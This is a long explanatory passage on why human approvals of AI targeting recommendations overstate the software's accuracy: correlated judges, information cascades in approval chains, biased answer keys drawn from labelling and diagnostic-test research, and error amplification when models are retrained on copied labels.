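Better judges do not necessarily share fewer errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different companies, each 91 to 93 per cent accurate at picking the better of two answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

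The same paper shows how treating each vote as a separate observation can mislead an evaluator. The researchers made ten judges by prompting each of five weaker models in two ways. They used the judges' votes on samples of 100 examples to test whether the judges preferred one set of answers to another. The test found a significant preference in 79 per cent of samples when it treated all 1,000 votes as separate observations, but in 52 per cent when it counted each example once. Similarly, an evaluator with three approvals for each of 1,000 recommendations has 1,000 observations, not 3,000.

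Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number describes variance and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. On one dataset, the three leading models had an effective number of 1.4, compared with 3.8 for a mixed group of eleven, but their majority vote was more accurate (93.3 per cent compared with 91.5).

The copy model shows another limit of the formula. If reviewers each copy the software 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the correlation between their errors is 0.67 across all recommendations, because nearly all of them make mistakes where the software does. Three such reviewers have an effective number of 1.3, and adding more could never raise it above 1.5. A majority vote among a thousand of them would approve almost every wrong recommendation, since 83 per cent of them approve each one. But an evaluator who knew that 97 per cent approve a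 right recommendation could easily distinguish the two cases from the full count of approvals, which a majority vote discards. If the reviewers all copy the same recommendations, no method of counting can distinguish them.

### Approvals passed up a chain

The reviewers discussed so far see the software's answer but not each other's. In a chain of command, each person also sees that the previous reviewer approved, which can make later approvals uninformative even if everyone studies the picture carefully.

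This is the information cascade described earlier, and two papers set out the theory in 1992. In one of them, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 per cent chance that restaurant A is better, and each person also has a private clue of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the clues favour B, but the person with the one clue for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's clue for B cancels the first person's clue for A, so the second person follows the initial belief and also goes to A. The third person learns nothing from the second person's choice, so is in the same position as the second and goes to A too. All 100 end up in restaurant A, although their clues taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

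Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often this goes wrong. In their basic model, the two options are equally likely to be best, each person's clue is right with probability *p*, and anyone who is evenly torn tosses a coin. A long line of people settles on the wrong option with probability

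(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

When people who are each right 85 per cent of the time decide in turn, seeing the earlier choices, a long queue of them settles on the wrong answer about 10 per cent of the time. Three such people voting without seeing each other's choices would reach the wrong majority only 6 per cent of the time, so three separate opinions are better than a queue of any length.

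In a targeting chain, the software makes its recommendation first. Suppose its precision is 0.80, and an analyst, a supervisor and a commander then review each recommendation in turn. All three study the picture, have the usual 85 and 15 per cent rates with independent errors, and want to make as few mistakes as possible.

If the analyst thinks the picture shows a lorry, the probability that the recommendation is right falls to 0.41, so the analyst rejects it. An approval therefore reflects the analyst's own reading and raises the probability to 0.958. The supervisor sees this approval. If the supervisor's own reading is "lorry", it cancels the analyst's reading and brings the probability back to 0.80, so the supervisor still approves. The commander can work out that the supervisor would have approved either way, and so also approves whatever their own reading. After three human approvals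 the probability is still 0.958, whereas three approvals made without seeing the others would have raised it to 0.999.

The supervisor in this example has good reason to approve regardless of their own reading. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the analyst passes on 680 right ones and 30 wrong ones. A supervisor who acted on their own reading would catch about 26 of the wrong ones but would also reject 102 right ones. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, the supervisor should instead reject whenever they read the target as a lorry. The commander would then be the first to approve regardless of their own reading, so high stakes delay the cascade by one step here but don't prevent it.

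The chain does much worse if the supervisor overestimates the analyst. Suppose the analyst copies 80 per cent of the time, but the supervisor assumes the analyst has checked everything and so approves whatever is passed on. The analyst's approval raises the probability only to 0.824, and it stays there however many people sign afterwards. A supervisor who knew about the copying would rely on their own reading, because a reading of "lorry" would bring the probability below one half. Their approval would therefore raise it to 0.964. Telling supervisors how often analysts copy could improve the outcome even if the analysts' behaviour didn't change.

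This is an example of the fragility that Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasised in 1992. A cascade is based on the information of the few people who acted before it started, so a little new public information can break it, even if millions have joined since. Someone who acts later with much better information can also break it.

They also found that the order in which people decide matters. If the most accurate person goes first, everyone else follows and contributes nothing. If the first person is slightly less accurate than the others, the second relies on their own judgement, and everyone after that is better off. Software that goes first can have the same effect as the most accurate person, because the analyst's best policy is to approve everything once the software's precision passes 0.85. At 0.84, the analyst approves 714 right recommendations and 24 wrong ones per 1,000. At 0.86, they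 approve 860 right ones and 140 wrong ones. This small improvement in the software multiplies the number of wrong approvals by almost six, and nobody further up the chain has a reason to catch them.

As a remedy, Banerjee suggests that people who did not yet know their place in the line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice, so that each early choice would reveal the clue behind it. In a targeting chain, the analyst and the supervisor would each record a judgement before seeing the software's answer or each other's.

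In the cascade models, everyone in the line answers the same question, but a chain of command may not work that way. The analyst may be deciding whether the vehicle is a launcher, the supervisor whether a strike would be lawful, and the commander whether the target is worth a missile. Their approvals could then all be independent judgements, but only the analyst's would be about what is in the picture.

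## What happens when approvals are used to measure the model's accuracy?

Evaluators usually test recognition software on examples with known answers and count how often it gets them right. If those answers are analysts' approvals, the software has influenced the answers it is tested against, because the analysts saw its output before giving their own judgment. Each time an analyst approves a mistake, the test counts that mistake as correct.

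The software's score against this key is the approval rate. In the earlier example, that is 71 per cent if analysts work blind and 94.2 per cent if they copy 80 per cent of the recommendations. Copying 80 per cent closes 80 per cent of the gap between the blind score and a perfect one, and the same holds for any copy rate. The blind score itself understates the software's accuracy here, because the software loses points when blind analysts make mistakes.

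Inflated scores do more harm because the inflation differs between programs. Suppose a developer offers a replacement that is never wrong, and an evaluator tests it and the current software on 1,000 objects that the current software recommended. Each program's score is the share of objects on which it matches the key.

| Answer key | Current software, right 80% of the time | Flawless replacement |
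|---|---|---|
| The truth | 80% | 100% |
| Blind labels | 71% | 85% |
| Approvals, with a copy rate of 0.8 | 94.2% | 81% |

The replacement loses points on the 166 wrong recommendations that analysts approved and on 24 correct ones that they rejected. Scores based on blind labels are too low for both programs but rank them correctly. Scores based on approvals reverse the ranking once analysts copy the recommendations more than about 41 per cent of the time, so an evaluator who relied on approvals would keep the worse program.

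### How much scores rise in practice

Schroeder and colleagues measured the inflation with 410 online workers (350 in the published abstract). The main material was 200 excerpts from recorded conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination. Workers chose from 20 tags, such as "Employers" for a speaker whose job had influenced a health decision. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag entered the answer key if at least three of them chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, either as a line of text or as answers already highlighted on the form.

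Without suggestions, a majority of workers agreed with 40 per cent of GPT-4's tags. With suggestions on the screen, a majority agreed with 81 to 87 per cent, depending on the format. The rise in full agreement from 8 to 38 per cent, mentioned earlier, comes from the same calculation but counts only the GPT-4 tags that all five workers gave, so it measures agreement with the software as well as agreement among the workers.

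The researchers then did what a careless evaluator would do and graded GPT-4 against each key. They used the *F1 score*, which combines precision with *recall*, the share of the true cases that the software found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines the share of a program's recommendations that are right with the share of targets it finds. It is 1 for a perfect program and is otherwise closer to the lower of the two shares. Software that is right in 80 per cent of its recommendations but finds only half of the targets has an F1 of 0.62. GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 tags was 0.47 against the answer key from unassisted workers and 0.79 against the key from workers who had seen its suggestions. Meta's Llama scored 0.44 against the unassisted key and 0.79 against the key from workers who had seen Llama's suggestions.

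GPT-4's tags hadn't changed between the two tests. The rise was uneven. Its F1 went from 0.20 to 0.76 on the tag for health education by community organisations, where it had one of its lowest unassisted scores, but stayed at 0.81 on the tag where it had scored best. A key made from reviewed suggestions can thus hide poor performance where the software is weakest.

Seeing a model's suggestions can also change people's conclusions about the world. Unassisted workers found four excerpts in which a speaker had based a decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. An intelligence estimate that counted approved launchers could be wrong for the same reason, even if nobody used the approvals to measure the model's accuracy.

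GPT-4's real accuracy may not have been 0.47, because the tags require interpretation and the workers may have learned something from the suggestions. About 12 per cent of answers to basic comprehension questions were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups, so the suggestions had not obviously stopped people from thinking. But if assisted labels are better, they should not depend much on which program made the suggestions. Researchers can test this by having people review the output of two programs on the same material.

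### Two parsers and three answer keys

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) ran this test on parsers, programs that link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and name the grammatical relation, such as "subject". The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which a parser gets both the link and the relation right. Linguists had long built answer keys for parsers by correcting a parser's output, because this is faster than labelling sentences from scratch.

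The researchers had five MIT students work on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. The students had already trained for two months and worked on such sentences for five more. For each sentence, the researchers assigned the students to roles at random. One student analysed the sentence from scratch and a second corrected that analysis. A third and a fourth corrected the output of two programs, the Turbo parser and the RBG parser respectively, and the fifth acted as judge. Reviewers didn't know whether they were correcting a person's analysis or a program's. The form had a mark beside every word, and the reviewer had to either delete the mark or add a correction after it, so nobody could approve a line by ignoring it.

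| Answer key | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well against the key made only by people, but each led by several points when the key came from corrections of its own output. An evaluator could have found either parser better, or the two equal, by choosing which parser's output, if any, the reviewers saw.

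Berzak and colleagues measure the inflation as the share of a parser's errors that disappear when the answer key changes, which was 39 per cent for Turbo and 32 per cent for RBG. In the copy model, this share equals the copy rate. The annotators were trained and used a form designed to prevent passive approval, yet their labels still look like those of reviewers who copy about a third of the time. For Schroeder and colleagues' workers, the same calculation on the confirmed tags gives 68 to 78 per cent, but this describes the majority vote of five people, not individual workers.

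Each parser also did better on the other's corrected output than on the answer key made by people. Both had learned from the same collection of analysed sentences, so they made some of the same mistakes, and when a reviewer missed one parser's mistake, the other often got credit for making it too. If two targeting programs learned from the same archive of images, approvals of the first program's recommendations would also raise the second's score, though by less. A key built from those approvals could not reveal errors common to both programs.

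A student judge ranked the competing answers wherever the keys differed, without knowing where each came from. Judges preferred the answer from the key made by people in 57 to 64 per cent of cases, so the higher scores did not come from better labels. This result contradicts an influential 1993 study for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of analysed English, which found that correcting a program's output gave better labels than working from scratch. Berzak and colleagues changed the comparison by having a second person check the human work. That is fairer to people than the older design, but two people worked on each human analysis and only one on each parser's, so some of the difference in quality may come from the extra person.

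Judges preferred the human answer 74 to 85 per cent of the time when a reviewer had approved an answer that the other parser disagreed with, but only 52 to 58 per cent of the time when both parsers had given the approved answer. Disagreement between the parsers was therefore a good sign that an approval needed checking.

### Does the effect carry over to pictures of vehicles?

Whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher is a matter of fact, so if an analyst approves a lorry as one, the answer key contains an error that falsely raises the software's score. By contrast, people could argue that the assisted key for Schroeder and colleagues' tags was a legitimate alternative reading.

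The size of the effect should not carry over to target recommendations. Unassisted workers rejected 60 per cent of GPT-4's tags, which left suggestions a lot of room to raise the score. Analysts judging blind would reject far fewer recommendations from good software, and a visible fact makes it easier for them to stand by a disagreement. The workers were also not specialists in the material.

Studies of image labelling support a smaller effect, but not a negligible one. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, compared how often people chose a category for an image with and without seeing it proposed. The proposal raised the share by about 5 points for everyday objects and for images of turkeys, 6 for plankton and 12 for images of mouse bone. To describe this behaviour, they use the formula

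chance of accepting = δ + (1 − δ) × chance of choosing that category unprompted

apart from a small adjustment at the upper end. This is the copy model, with δ as the copy rate. Their estimates of δ from the user study were 10 per cent for everyday objects, 22 for turkeys, 36 for mouse bone and 58 for plankton.

In the plankton data, the proposal added only 6 points even though the copy rate was above half, because people would have chosen the proposed category 86 per cent of the time anyway and copying could change only the remaining 14 per cent. If an evaluator ran a blind comparison on easy pictures and found that seeing the recommendation raised approvals by only a few points, they could wrongly conclude that analysts rarely copy. Those few points would still include most of the software's errors. Schmarje and colleagues also observe that people accept less likely proposals when image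 quality is lower, which is a concern for anyone reading satellite pictures through haze.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, studied a task closer to a targeting analyst's, because their annotators judged objects inside boxes. The proposed categories came from earlier annotators, not from software. Seeing the proposed category raised the share of people who chose it by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, 7.0 for a general set of photographs and 6.1 for one set of street scenes. For another set of street scenes, KITTI, the share fell by 1.8 points. The researchers attribute the variation to how ambiguous the pictures are and how distinct the categories look. A car is easy to tell from a pedestrian in most photographs, but telling a launcher from a lorry of the same length, seen from above, may be closer to classifying the kitchen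 objects.

Analysts may also miss the right answer even when one exists. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, every table had a correct answer, but participants still missed most of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. Some military categories are harder still. Whether a building is a command post depends on what people are doing inside it, and whether a man with a rifle is a fighter depends on why he is carrying it. A picture may not show either. For such targets, the text-labelling results are probably the better guide.

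### Medicine's names for these faults

Doctors who evaluate a diagnostic test face the same problem. They call the test being evaluated the *index test* and whatever stands in for the truth the *reference standard*. When the software is the index test and analysts' approvals are the reference standard, two classic faults occur together.

*Incorporation bias* occurs when the index test forms part of its own reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* illustrates it with a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery. If the reference standard is whether the patient had surgery, the X-ray will seem more accurate than it is, because the surgeons will have looked at it when they decided. The same article criticises three studies of a police method for detecting drug use, in which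 a sobriety test served as both index test and reference for impairment. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a closer parallel to targeting, a study of scans for blocked shunts (tubes that drain fluid from the brain) that took the doctors' decision to operate as the truth. An evaluator who counts a strike, or the approval that led to it, as proof that the target was real makes the same mistake.

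In *review bias*, which is subtler, the reference standard is a separate examination, but the person reading it knows the result of the index test. In the radiology article's example, researchers compared ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins, but did not indicate that the X-rays were read independently of the ultrasound results. A reader who knows that the ultrasound was positive may search the X-ray harder for a clot.

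An analyst who copies the recommendation introduces incorporation bias, because the label is then the software's answer. An analyst who studies the image after seeing the software's label "launcher" introduces review bias. A battle damage assessment avoids incorporation bias, but not review bias if its writer knew of the recommendation.

Both faults are on QUADAS, the standard checklist for grading diagnostic studies, as *Quality and Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in TB, HIV and Malaria* describes, and they are still common. In *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, a review of tests for blood clots, only 120 of 308 studies had a low risk of bias in every category. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* examined 18 studies of a newer blood marker for infection in newborns. In ten of them, the reference standard included the older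 marker that the newer one was compared with. This favors the older marker, just as using approvals to measure accuracy favors whichever program the analysts were using.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, measured how much the choice of reference can matter. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without help from deliberately imperfect software trained on a public archive's labels. Scored against those labels, the students improved from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent with the software's help. A radiologist and two trainees then read the X-rays without seeing the archive labels or the software's answers, and as a panel they could classify 27 of the images. On those 27, the students improved from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

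Most of the gain measured against the archive's labels came from the 23 images that the panel placed in the uncertain middle grade. On those images, the software's answers moved students 7.7 points towards the archive's label, compared with 2.5 points on the clearer images. So the software appeared to help most where agreeing with the archive was the weakest evidence of being right.

Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the measured benefit depended on which of two expert references they used. On the same 27 images, the archive's labels also gave a small gain that was not significant, so leaving out the doubtful images mattered more than correcting labels. The panel's members often disagreed with one another, and the software's mistakes didn't particularly match the archive's. But on two images the software and the archive were both wrong by the panel's reading, and the archive's labels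 had counted 51 student answers as correct because they agreed with the software's mistake.

### Targets that nobody checked

The third fault, *partial verification bias*, occurs when only some of the tested cases receive the reference test and the result of the index test influences which ones. It is as common as the other two. In *O6-Methylguanine-DNA methyltransferase protein expression by immunohistochemistry in brain and non-brain systemic tumours*, a review of studies of a tumour test, about two thirds of the studies had not clearly avoided it.

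This fault distorts the score even if every approved target is struck and every damage report correctly states what was there. With the earlier figures for blind analysts, the software's accuracy calculated from the reports would be 96 per cent instead of 80, because analysts had removed most of its errors before anyone checked. If the analysts copy the software 80 per cent of the time, the calculated accuracy would be 82 per cent. Careful analysts therefore make the software look better in this test, and the evaluator can correct for this only by finding out what the rejected objects were.

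The larger gap is that the record has no entries for objects the software never flagged. Recall, which doctors call *sensitivity*, is the share of real cases that a test detects, and it can't be calculated from approvals, however many there are.

In the earlier example, the software flagged 90 of 100 launchers and 20 of 100 pipe lorries. Suppose another program flags 45 of the launchers and 10 of the lorries. Its precision is the same, 82 per cent, and analysts would approve its recommendations at the same rate. It would make half as many recommendations, but an evaluator who doesn't know how many launchers were in the region can't tell whether the program missed some or there were fewer to find.

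Recall calculated from the approval record would always be 100 per cent, because the record contains only targets that the software flagged. Using the approval rate of 94.2 per cent as precision would then give an F1 score of 0.97. If the software's real precision is 0.80 and it finds half of the targets, its true F1 score is 0.62. Developers who tuned the software to raise its approval rate would also have a reason to make it flag fewer targets. A version that flagged only the 30 most obvious launchers would have perfect precision and a very high approval rate, but would miss the other 70.

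Work by Penquitt and colleagues suggests that missed objects are the more common problem, at least in ordinary photographs. They had people mark every visible object in four well-known research datasets of labelled images, then compared the results with the original labels. The original annotators had chosen the wrong category in at most 2.6 per cent of cases, but the objects they had missed amounted to between 8 and 57 per cent of the number they had labelled. The original labels came from people rather than software, but the comparison shows that errors are mostly missed objects when nobody searches the whole picture. An analyst's approval checks the category, which was rarely wrong in these datasets.

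Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or in crowds. When the researchers counted only larger objects on which at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the missing share fell to between 2 and 7 per cent. Many objects in the KITTI street scenes were also in areas the original annotators had marked to be ignored. But vehicles in satellite images are often small, and those an enemy wants to protect are probably hidden.

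The fuller labels changed the detectors' scores considerably. Penquitt and colleagues used average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections. On KITTI, RT-DETR, a detector trained on the original labels, scored 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the fuller ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its supposed false alarms were real objects that the first annotators had left out. The ranking of these two detectors therefore reversed. The order of the detectors was largely stable on the other collections, and the change in what counted as an object on KITTI probably explains part of the reversal.

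When experts checked samples of the labels from the second search, they found that 4 to 12 per cent of visible objects were still missing, compared with 11 to 41 per cent in the original labels. A search of the images that the software passed over would therefore somewhat underestimate its misses, but the approval record provides no estimate of them.

Analysts sometimes notice a launcher the software didn't flag, and a unit could log these finds, but their number would depend on how much the analysts search for themselves. In Skitka's flight simulator, students with an automated aid were much worse than students without one at noticing the events the aid failed to announce. If analysts came to rely on the yellow boxes in the same way, they would report fewer missed targets each month, and the software's recall would appear to improve.

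## What happens when approvals are used to train the next model?

A wrong approval used only for testing distorts a test score once, but if developers also train on it, the next model can learn the mistake and show it to analysts again. This doesn't always happen, because developers often get good models from labels with many errors. The result depends more on the pattern of the errors than on how many there are.

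### Random errors, class errors and case errors

Researchers call errors in training labels *label noise*. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes three common types. In the mildest, every label has the same chance of being wrong. In *class-conditional noise*, the chance depends on the true category, so people might mislabel trucks more often than launchers, but every truck is equally likely to be mislabeled. In *instance-dependent noise*, the chance also varies between objects of the same category. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurred X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a clear one.

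Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that a learner can overcome the mildest kind. They imagine a customs official learning to spot smugglers from past inspections, some of which missed a stash or caught a traveller whose bag someone else had used. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, which is below one half, and a candidate rule misclassifies a share *d* of the objects. The rule disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong:

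disagreement = *d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η)

If a share η of the labels is wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with that share, and every other rule disagrees with more. If 30 per cent of labels are wrong, a rule that misclassifies a tenth of the objects disagrees with 34 per cent of the labels, compared with 30 per cent for the perfect rule. Chance can hide this gap in a small sample. With enough examples, the perfect rule will almost certainly have the fewest disagreements, so the learner can find it by choosing the rule that best fits the faulty labels.

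Training on labels with random errors takes more data. Angluin and Laird's bound on the number of examples grows with 1 / (1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate. The bound is about six times as large at a 30 per cent error rate as at a rate near zero, and a hundred times as large at 45 per cent. At 50 per cent the labels contain no information.

Class-conditional noise, where the rate of labelling errors depends on the true class, needs a correction as well as more data. Suppose people mislabel 10 per cent of launchers as trucks and 60 per cent of trucks as launchers. Most trucks then have the label "launcher", and collecting more labels won't change that. A developer who knows both rates can correct for this by raising the predicted probability needed to classify an object as a launcher from 50 per cent to 75, halfway between the 60 per cent of trucks and the 90 per cent of launchers that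 people label "launcher". *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) explains that a model can learn to rank objects directly from such labels, and that the only difficulty is choosing the threshold.

*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) gives a general method for constructing an altered measure of error from the noise rates and the measure a developer wants to minimise. Minimising the altered measure on noisy labels produces the same model as minimising the original on clean ones. Natarajan and colleagues (2013) proved the special case in which the measure is a plain count of mistakes, and also bounded the resulting model's error, according to *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation* (2026). The usual condition is that the two error rates add up to less than 1, and in the example they add up to 0.7.

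When errors depend on the individual case, the rule that fits the labels best may be wrong even if most labels are right. Angluin and Laird show this with two items, *a* and *b*, that both belong to the category. Item *a* makes up 10 per cent of the examples and gets a wrong label 60 per cent of the time. Item *b* makes up the other 90 per cent and gets a wrong label 48 per cent of the time. The true rule, which includes both items, disagrees with the 49.2 per cent of labels that are wrong. A rule that includes only *b* disagrees with 47.2 per cent of labels. Choosing the rule that fits best therefore selects the false one, and more examples make that outcome more certain.

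*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes models of label noise that a learner can still overcome, such as the Massart and Tsybakov models. In both, the chance of a wrong label varies from case to case but doesn't go above one half. When analysts copy the old model's answers, that chance can rise above one half for exactly the objects the old model got wrong.

### A thousand water trucks

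Suppose the old model flags 5,000 vehicles as missile launchers. Of these, 4,000 are launchers and 1,000 are water trucks, whose long tanks look like launch tubes from above. As in the earlier examples, analysts copy the software 80 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, they accept 85 per cent of correct recommendations and 15 per cent of wrong ones. They approve about 830 of the water trucks and reject 170.

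A developer trains a new model on these entries. Even if the model can tell water trucks from launchers, nothing in the pictures separates the 830 approved trucks from the 170 rejected ones. The model therefore fits the labels best by calling every water truck a launcher, which repeats the old model's mistake. Blind analysts would have marked only about 150 of the trucks as launchers, and the new model would have learned the right answer from the other 850.

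The next table gives the chance that the more common label is correct, depending on how many labels the developer has for similar water trucks.

| Source of the labels | Wrong labels per 1,000 trucks | With 1 label | With 5 labels | With 25 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind analysts | 150 | 85% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Correct labels, 30% flipped at random | 300 | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Copy rate of 0.5 | 575 | 43% | 36% | 22% |
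| Copy rate of 0.8 | 830 | 17% | 4% | under 0.01% |

Random errors average out because each one is as likely to fall on one truck as on another, so the right label remains the most common. Errors copied from the old model, a form of *correlated label noise*, favor the same wrong label, so adding data makes the new model more certain of the wrong answer.

The turning point is the copy rate at which half of the labels on water trucks are wrong:

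*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.15 = 0.5, so *c* = 0.35 / 0.85 ≈ 0.41

Above a copy rate of 0.41, the majority label stays wrong no matter how much data the developer adds. Approvals also began to rank a flawless replacement below the current software at this rate, for the same reason. This threshold depends on the analysts' skill. It is 0.5 if they never make a mistake when they look, and falls to 0.17 if they would accept 40 per cent of the water trucks without seeing the machine's recommendation.

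Some of the copy rates measured in experiments are close to this turning point. The trained students in Berzak and colleagues' experiment labelled sentences as if they copied 32 to 39 per cent of the time. That is just safe if reviewers working blind make errors 15 per cent of the time. If they make errors 25 per cent of the time, the turning point is 33 per cent, and most of the students' range is above it. The rate estimated for plankton images, 58 per cent, is above the turning point at either error rate.

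The number of wrong labels is a poor guide to how much they harm the next model. In the copying analysts' record, 950 of the 5,000 entries (19 per cent) are wrong, including the 120 launchers they rejected. Randomly flipping 30 per cent of the labels would make 1,500 wrong, but the copying analysts' record trains a worse model because its errors are concentrated on the water trucks.

Angluin and Laird's method for estimating the noise would not reveal the problem. They show that the learner doesn't need to know the noise rate in advance, because the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with the recorded labels is a good estimate of it. In this record, the rule "everything the old model flagged is a launcher" disagrees with only 290 of the 5,000 entries, or 5.8 per cent, while the true labels differ from 19 per cent of them. The method would therefore select the old model's answers and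 estimate the noise at 5.8 per cent.

Correcting by class would also fail if the developer used average rates. In the earlier invented example, the software flagged 2.5 per cent of harmless objects, so 1,000 flagged trucks imply 40,000 harmless objects. If the developer labels the 39,000 unflagged ones "not a launcher", 830 of the 40,000 labels, or about 2 per cent, are wrong. A correction for 2 per cent noise would barely correct the flagged trucks, where 83 per cent of the labels are wrong. This is why *Model-agnostic information transfer* requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 for every case, not just on average.

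Case-dependent errors also recur. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) corrupted the labels of the same items ten separate times with each kind of noise. Class-dependent noise spread errors evenly across the items in a class, while noise generated with a language model repeatedly mislabelled the same items. A fresh round of labels helps with the first kind of noise but would mostly reproduce the second.

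### The corrections are in the rejections

In the example, the rejections are useful for correcting errors on water trucks, while the approvals are nearly useless. Analysts reject 170 of every 1,000 water trucks and 30 of every 1,000 launchers, a ratio of 5.67, which is the same as for blind analysts. A model that learned the rejection rate for each kind of vehicle would predict far more rejections for water trucks than for launchers, even though most labels on both say "launcher".

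Ordinary training discards this difference because it counts each entry once. A developer could instead count each rejection *w* times. The model would then classify the trucks correctly if 170*w* is more than 830, so *w* must be above about 4.9. It would still classify the launchers correctly if 30*w* is less than 970, so *w* must be below about 32. The class-conditional correction puts the dividing line at an approval rate of 90 per cent, halfway between 83 and 97 per cent, which is equivalent to setting *w* to 9.

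| Copy rate | Rejected per 1,000 water trucks | Rejected per 1,000 launchers | Weights that get both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | 150 | 0.2 to 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 425 | 75 | 1.4 to 12 |
| 0.8 | 170 | 30 | 4.9 to 32 |
| 0.95 | 43 | 8 | 23 to 132 |

No single weight works in every row. A weight of 9 corrects the misclassified trucks at a copy rate of 0.8 but not at 0.95, and if the analysts were working independently, it causes real launchers to be classified as trucks. The developer has to know roughly how much the analysts copy, and can't work this out from approvals and rejections alone, for the same reason that an approval rate doesn't show the software's precision.

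*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) states this problem in general form. Without prior knowledge or structural assumptions, nobody can recover the true noise rates from noisy labels, even in the easier setting where the noise depends only on the class. *MIND* (2026), which deals with errors that a model has introduced into labels, faces the same obstacle, so it assumes that those errors fall into a limited number of patterns. Its theorem requires data that show the patterns clearly enough to separate them. Raw data may not, so the method relies on the network to learn a representation that does. For targeting, a modest set of blind labels looks like a safer source of the missing rates than such an assumption.

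Heavier weights also increase the effect of rejections made for reasons other than a wrong identification. An analyst may reject a real launcher because it stands beside a hospital or because nobody needs to strike it today. If that happens to another 100 of every 1,000 launchers, the highest safe weight at a copy rate of 0.8 falls from 32 to less than 7. Continuing to use a weight of 9 would then train the software to miss launchers. Recording the reason for each rejection would avoid this.

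Weighting also cannot recover corrections that analysts never made. In the earlier case where analysts copied 95 per cent of wrong recommendations and 75 per cent of right ones, they rejected 4.25 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 3.75 per cent of the right ones. Each rejection would have to count between about 23 and 26 times as much as an approval to get both kinds of vehicle right, and no developer could know the rates well enough to find that range.

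### Hospital models that learn from their own false alarms

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studies a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die and is repeatedly retrained on labels it has influenced. If the model wrongly predicts death and doctors believe it, they may switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient may then die. The next version of the model learns from the recorded death that such patients die.

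Adam and colleagues simulated this with records of 31,269 stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. When the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, they changed the patient's label from survival to death, either every time or with a set probability that represented the doctors' trust in the model. Then they updated the model and repeated the process. When doctors always followed the model, the false-positive rate, the share of survivors the model predicted would die, rose with every update. A model trained on the first two years and never updated did better than one repeatedly updated on the affected labels, although updating was clearly better when the labels were clean.

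In one run, false alarms kept rising while AUC, the usual summary score, stayed stable. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but its dividing line had moved. Similarly, the water trucks still get more rejections than launchers do, even when the model calls both of them launchers.

Doctors who followed the model only 50 to 90 per cent of the time slowed the rise. Their own accuracy mattered much less, since varying their false-positive rate between 1 and 20 per cent gave similar curves.

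The researchers also tried leaving suspect cases out of each update. The most effective method, though the crudest, was to drop every case that the model had predicted as positive. It did nearly as well as an ideal filter that removed all the wrong labels and no others. An accept or reject record contains only positive predictions, so applying this method would mean discarding the whole record, including the useful rejections. Whether the loss is worth it probably depends on the copy rate and on how many independent labels the developer can get elsewhere.

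A follow-up by the same group, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, tested neural networks on the hospital records and on data about income and credit risk. Three of its findings bear on targeting:

- Larger networks deteriorated faster when the starting false-positive rate was 20 per cent, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. The deepest network was better than the simplest model on clean labels, given enough data, and worse on corrupted ones. At a starting rate of 10 per cent, size made no clear difference.
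- Methods that look for mislabelled examples found copied errors harder to detect than random ones. On the credit data, none did better than chance at finding copied errors.
- Frequent updates did no extra harm if developers kept all the old data, including the original training set. They did harm if each update used only recent data, because the affected labels then made up a larger share.

The second finding suggests that developers can't rely on software to clean an approval record. Cleaning software tends to look for labels that clash with the rest of the data, so it can miss a thousand water trucks that mostly have the same wrong label.

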